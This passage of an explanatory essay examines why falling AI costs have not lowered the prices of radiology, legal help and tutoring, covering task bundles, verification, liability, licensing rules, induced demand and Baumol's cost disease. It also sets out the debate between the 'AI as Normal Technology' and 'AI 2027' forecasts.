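The timing in this forecast is unclear. Wright and colleagues expect five to seven years of higher use, ending by 2033. But they also expect the running total of extra spending to peak in the late 2030s, which can happen only if yearly spending stays above the baseline until then. On that reading, AI would still be adding to America's medical bills in February 2035, when Gates's deadline for free medical advice arrives, and both forecasts could come true. The $5.9 trillion figure comes from a model that depends heavily on how much extra care people seek, which nobody has measured for a system with free AI diagnosis. The firm also sells research to health technology investors, who have an interest in the idea that AI will transform the industry.

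The usual reply to such figures is that people were going without this care before. Wright and colleagues report that more than 83 million Americans live in areas short of primary care. If a chatbot persuades one of them to see a doctor about chest pain, spending rises, but the patient may live longer. A needless scan also raises spending, so we can't tell from spending alone whether the extra care was useful.

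This reply is stronger for follow-up care than for billing. Treating a condition that was previously missed gives the patient something new, but the patient gets the same visit as before when the doctor's notes now support a higher charge. At most, the doctor is being paid for work that used to go unrecorded. That may be fair to the doctor, but the payer is charged more for the visit.

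## Why has cheap AI not made expert services cheap?

The cost of running AI has fallen about 13-fold a year, while doctors' and lawyers' fees have mostly followed the trends they were already on. There are at least five explanations for this, and they could all be true at once. But they have different implications for where prices should fall first and what would have to change before prices fell further.

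### Reading the scan is only part of the job

A fee pays for a bundle of tasks, and AI may do only some of them. If one task accounts for a share *s* of the cost of a service, and AI makes that task *k* times cheaper, the total cost falls by

*s* × (1 − 1/*k*)

This can never exceed *s*, however cheap AI becomes.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists concerned reading scans, which is only part of their job. In late 2012, researchers followed diagnostic radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*, the radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 43.8% on other activities, such as supervising scans. If every hour of their time costs the same, reading's share of the cost, *s*, is 0.364. Making the reading 13 times cheaper would then cut the cost of a radiologist's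 work by 33.6%, and making it free would save only another 2.8 percentage points. The patient's bill would fall by a smaller percentage, because it also covers the scanner, the technicians and the building. If the radiologist's fee is $100 of a $500 bill, free reading would save at most $36, or about 7% of the bill.

The share varies between jobs. In another study reported by AuntMinnie, thirteen pediatric radiologists spent 52% of their time interpreting images. Mousa uses the 2012 study in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* to argue that radiologists who read images faster may do more of their other work. A reader replied that many radiologists now work from home and have almost no contact with patients. For them *s* could be 0.9, and the maximum savings would be much larger.

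Some of the other tasks can also move to cheaper staff or to software. AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours* describes an Australian practice where one assistant took over nearly 680 hours of such work in a year. The practice has more than 60 radiologists, so the average saving was only about 11 hours each.

AI may have more room to lower prices in small law firms. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 survey in which lawyers charged an average of $260 an hour but collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day, or $416. They spent much of the rest of the day finding clients, doing administration and chasing bills. If AI took over enough of this office work to double the paid hours, without drafting any legal documents, a lawyer could charge $130 an hour and take in the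 same amount.

If the bundle explanation is right, prices and incomes should fall fastest where the automated task is nearly the whole product. That fits the losses among freelance writers and at the homework-help company Chegg. It also fits tutoring. AI can explain algebra, but the low use of AI tutors suggests that getting a student to work is a separate task. Even under this explanation, though, the cost of a radiologist's work could have fallen by a third, and nothing like that has happened. Part of the reason is that AI rarely does even the scan reading without a doctor.

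### Somebody has to check the work and answer for it

An AI draft doesn't make an expert service cheap if an expert still has to check it. Suppose a radiologist's time costs $5 a minute and a report takes ten minutes, for a total of $50. If AI drafts the report for three cents and the radiologist spends six minutes checking it against the scan, the cost falls to about $30. A further 13-fold drop in the price of AI would save less than three cents.

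Better average accuracy may not shorten those six minutes. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that even an AI more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes a person would not. The radiologist therefore has to evaluate each decision, he says. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

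In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) separates accuracy from reliability. An AI agent that scores 70% might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company could let it do those tasks unsupervised. But if it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, someone would have to check everything. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The economist Daron Acemoglu has the same trouble with dictation software, according to Inc. Russia. Its makers advertised 99% accuracy, but he rereads every message because the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence.

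Liability also adds cost. If a hospital let AI sign reports alone, and one report in 1,000 led to a $30,000 payout, the hospital would have to set aside $30 per report, as much as the radiologist's six minutes cost. Insurers also worry that one faulty software update could produce hundreds of claims in a week, whereas the occasional mistakes of a hundred doctors produce a few claims at a time. Mousa reports that many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

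A company can remove this obstacle by accepting the risk itself. Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. The company promises to cover harm from the software's misclassifications if the clinic takes good photographs and uses the system only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of the condition. If liability is what keeps prices up, unsupervised AI should spread first in services where the maker offers such a promise or where mistakes do little harm. Content moderation fits the second case, because a wrong decision usually means that one user loses one post. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

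It is less clear that the checking makes patients safer. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and found barely half of the cancers, while another group read the same films without prompts and found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clean. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. The software in the 2004 experiment was primitive, and the newer evidence is mostly from written cases. But if doctors' reviews stop catching errors, patients will be paying for a sign-off that protects the hospital and its insurer more than the patients themselves.

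### Rules about who may provide a service and charge for it

The US Food and Drug Administration requires more evidence for imaging software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Makers of assistive software have to show only that it performs as well as tools already on the market, while makers of autonomous software also have to show that it will refuse scans it can't handle, such as blurred ones. A company that retrains an approved model needs a new approval, so the products hospitals can buy tend to lag behind the best AI.

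Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says such rules keep radiologists doing work that AI could do. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, which quotes him, argues that AI isn't ready. Katz's claim is reasonable for screening mammograms, where AI has some of its best results, but it goes beyond the evidence for the full range of scans. Removing the rules would not by itself produce a system that can read them all.

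Payment rules can even make AI raise the price. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with computer assistance, so a clinic reading 10,000 a year could collect another $70,000. By 2010, about 74% of American mammograms had a computer-assisted reading. In a study of 43 community clinics, the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Adoption evidently depended much more on the extra payment than on the benefit to patients. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

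Law has stricter limits on who may give advice. Every state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, and in some places violations are a felony. Curl and colleagues describe the effect on people sued by debt collectors, more than 70% of whom lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defense based on the creditor's long delay in suing. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. A judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the order.

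A chatbot could explain laches for a fraction of a cent, but anyone who offers it for this purpose may be practicing law without a license. Even a small legal risk can outweigh the cost of running the AI. If a service helped 100,000 people at three cents each, the AI would cost $3,000. A single lawsuit that cost $500,000 to defend would be more than 160 times as expensive.

Most states also bar anyone but lawyers from owning a law firm, which makes it hard to build a large, cheap chain. Arizona dropped that restriction, and Utah lets companies apply for exemptions from its ownership and licensing rules. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorized businesses grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona. In Utah it fell from 39 to 11 after the state supreme court tightened the entry requirements, although regulators had received only 20 complaints. If the rules keep legal help expensive, simple legal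 work should become cheaper in Arizona than in similar states. The number of businesses shows that companies wanted to enter the market, but it doesn't measure whether clients paid less.

Licensing is a poor explanation for the rates that large companies pay lawyers. Those lawyers are already licensed and free to use AI, yet their rates have kept rising.

### Cheaper work can mean more work

When a service gets cheaper or faster, people may buy so much more of it that total spending rises. If the price of a scan falls by 30% and doctors order 60% more scans, spending rises by 12% (0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12).

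Demand for scans also rose when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Even so, hospitals did not lay off radiologists. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because results came back sooner. The median wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors began to order scans they had once reserved for exceptional cases.

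That growth was enough to keep radiologists busy with X-rays but perhaps not with CT. If use of each type of scan had grown by 60%, the work on X-rays would have risen by 26% (1.6 ÷ 1.27) and the work on CT would have fallen by 19% (1.6 ÷ 1.98). More demand therefore doesn't guarantee more jobs. Demand may not grow at all for some services, such as tax preparation, because most people need only one return a year however cheap it becomes.

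Growing demand explains rising employment and spending better than it explains why prices haven't fallen. If prices never fell, lower prices can't have attracted new customers. Growing demand can keep prices up only if there is also a shortage of experts. For example, if AI lets hospitals offer more scans but the number of radiologists is fixed for years by the length of their training, hospitals will compete for radiologists and pay them more.

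Lawsuits create extra demand in a different way, because each side wants to outdo the other. Suppose each side pays for 100 hours of legal work at $400 an hour, or $40,000. If AI halves the time needed to write a motion and both sides file twice as many, each still pays $40,000 and neither is more likely to win. Curl and colleagues argue that computers have already had this effect on discovery, the stage at which the two sides have to share documents, because documents became easier to search but far more numerous. A defense lawyers' association estimates that the parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page that reaches the trial. Among Fortune 200 companies, the average annual cost of large cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Those figures don't isolate the effect of computers, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is thin.

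Contracts have similarly grown longer, with merger agreements going from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. Wills should be different, since no opposing party is trying to write a better one. Their price has risen more slowly, which is consistent with this explanation, but the figures cover only one year.

### Wages elsewhere set the price of a tutor's hour

A service can become more expensive even when nothing about it changes. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, yet musicians' pay has risen with everyone else's, because otherwise few people would have become musicians. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

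Suppose a tutor and a programmer each earn $40 an hour. AI doubles what the programmer can produce, and over some years the programmer's pay rises to $60. The tutor still teaches one child at a time. If tutors could retrain as programmers, families would have to pay closer to $60 to keep them, so AI would have raised the price of tutoring without changing how tutors work.

How often this happens depends on how much of the economy AI speeds up. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that AI will do little for productivity in care work, construction, hospitality and personal services. It says manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their output would raise total output by only about 20%. Baumol's argument implies that households would then spend a growing share of their budgets on the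 services that AI does not make more productive.

This explanation fits lawyers and hospitals, whose prices have outpaced inflation, but not doctors, whose fees have lagged behind other prices since well before ChatGPT. Payment rules are a more likely explanation for doctors' fees, because Medicare sets its own fees and many private insurers use them as a guide. The effect could also reverse. If AI put programmers out of work instead of making them richer, some would become tutors, and the price of an hour's tutoring would fall.

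### Decades, or a few years?

People who accept all five explanations can still disagree about how long the obstacles will last. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect them to last for decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats new AI methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products as separate processes, each with its own limits on how fast it can go. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't predict that AI will have little effect.

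Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electricity, as Acemoglu notes in the essay summarized by Inc. Russia. He used such histories to forecast in 2024 that AI would automate about 5% of work within ten years. He expected AI to be capable of about 20% of work by the end of the 2020s and employers to automate only a quarter of that. He says that models have since improved faster than he expected, but that easily adopted products are still scarce. AI companies' behavior supports the second point. According to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, Anthropic has started a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside ordinary companies to get AI into use.

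The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, makes the best-known case for faster change. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a tool to predict infections while its doctors are already using ChatGPT. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also expects AI to begin improving itself between 2027 and 2035, and to become capable enough to help remove the remaining obstacles, including red tape.

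Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that having access to AI, or using it occasionally, is different from reorganizing work around it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old and have probably risen. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that many limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model can't remove them. A judge still needs time to decide a case, and a drug trial has to follow patients for years.

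The best argument that expert services could still become cheap is that past machines took over one task and left people to do the rest, while AI that could do a whole job would also do the checking, the paperwork and whatever new task became the bottleneck. Under the bundle formula, if AI does 36% of a $100 service for free, the lowest possible price is $64. That price falls to $48 at 52%, $10 at 90% and $1 at 99%. Prices could therefore change very little for years and then fall sharply as AI took over the last few tasks.

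This answer is convincing for the bundle and for checking, but weaker for licensing, where the obstacle is often people who benefit from the rule. Lawyers and business groups asked the Arizona and Utah supreme courts to limit their experiments. One court refused and the other tightened its requirements, and neither decision depended on how good the software was.

Today's fees can't settle the dispute, because both sides expected roughly what has happened so far. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, they agreed that AI would spread gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Three of the *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Both sides also expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years,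 so high scores can't settle the dispute either. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, so the recent acceleration inside Anthropic is some evidence against them. They also agreed that their view would have failed if strong AGI were in wide use by 2035.

A narrower test would be possible sooner. Suppose a company builds a system that can handle an uncontested divorce from first interview to final filing, accepts liability for its mistakes and gets permission to sell it in Arizona. If most couples there still pay a lawyer close to the old fee five years later, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the fee collapses within a year or two and other states quickly change their rules, *AI 2027* will have been right about how quickly the obstacles disappear.
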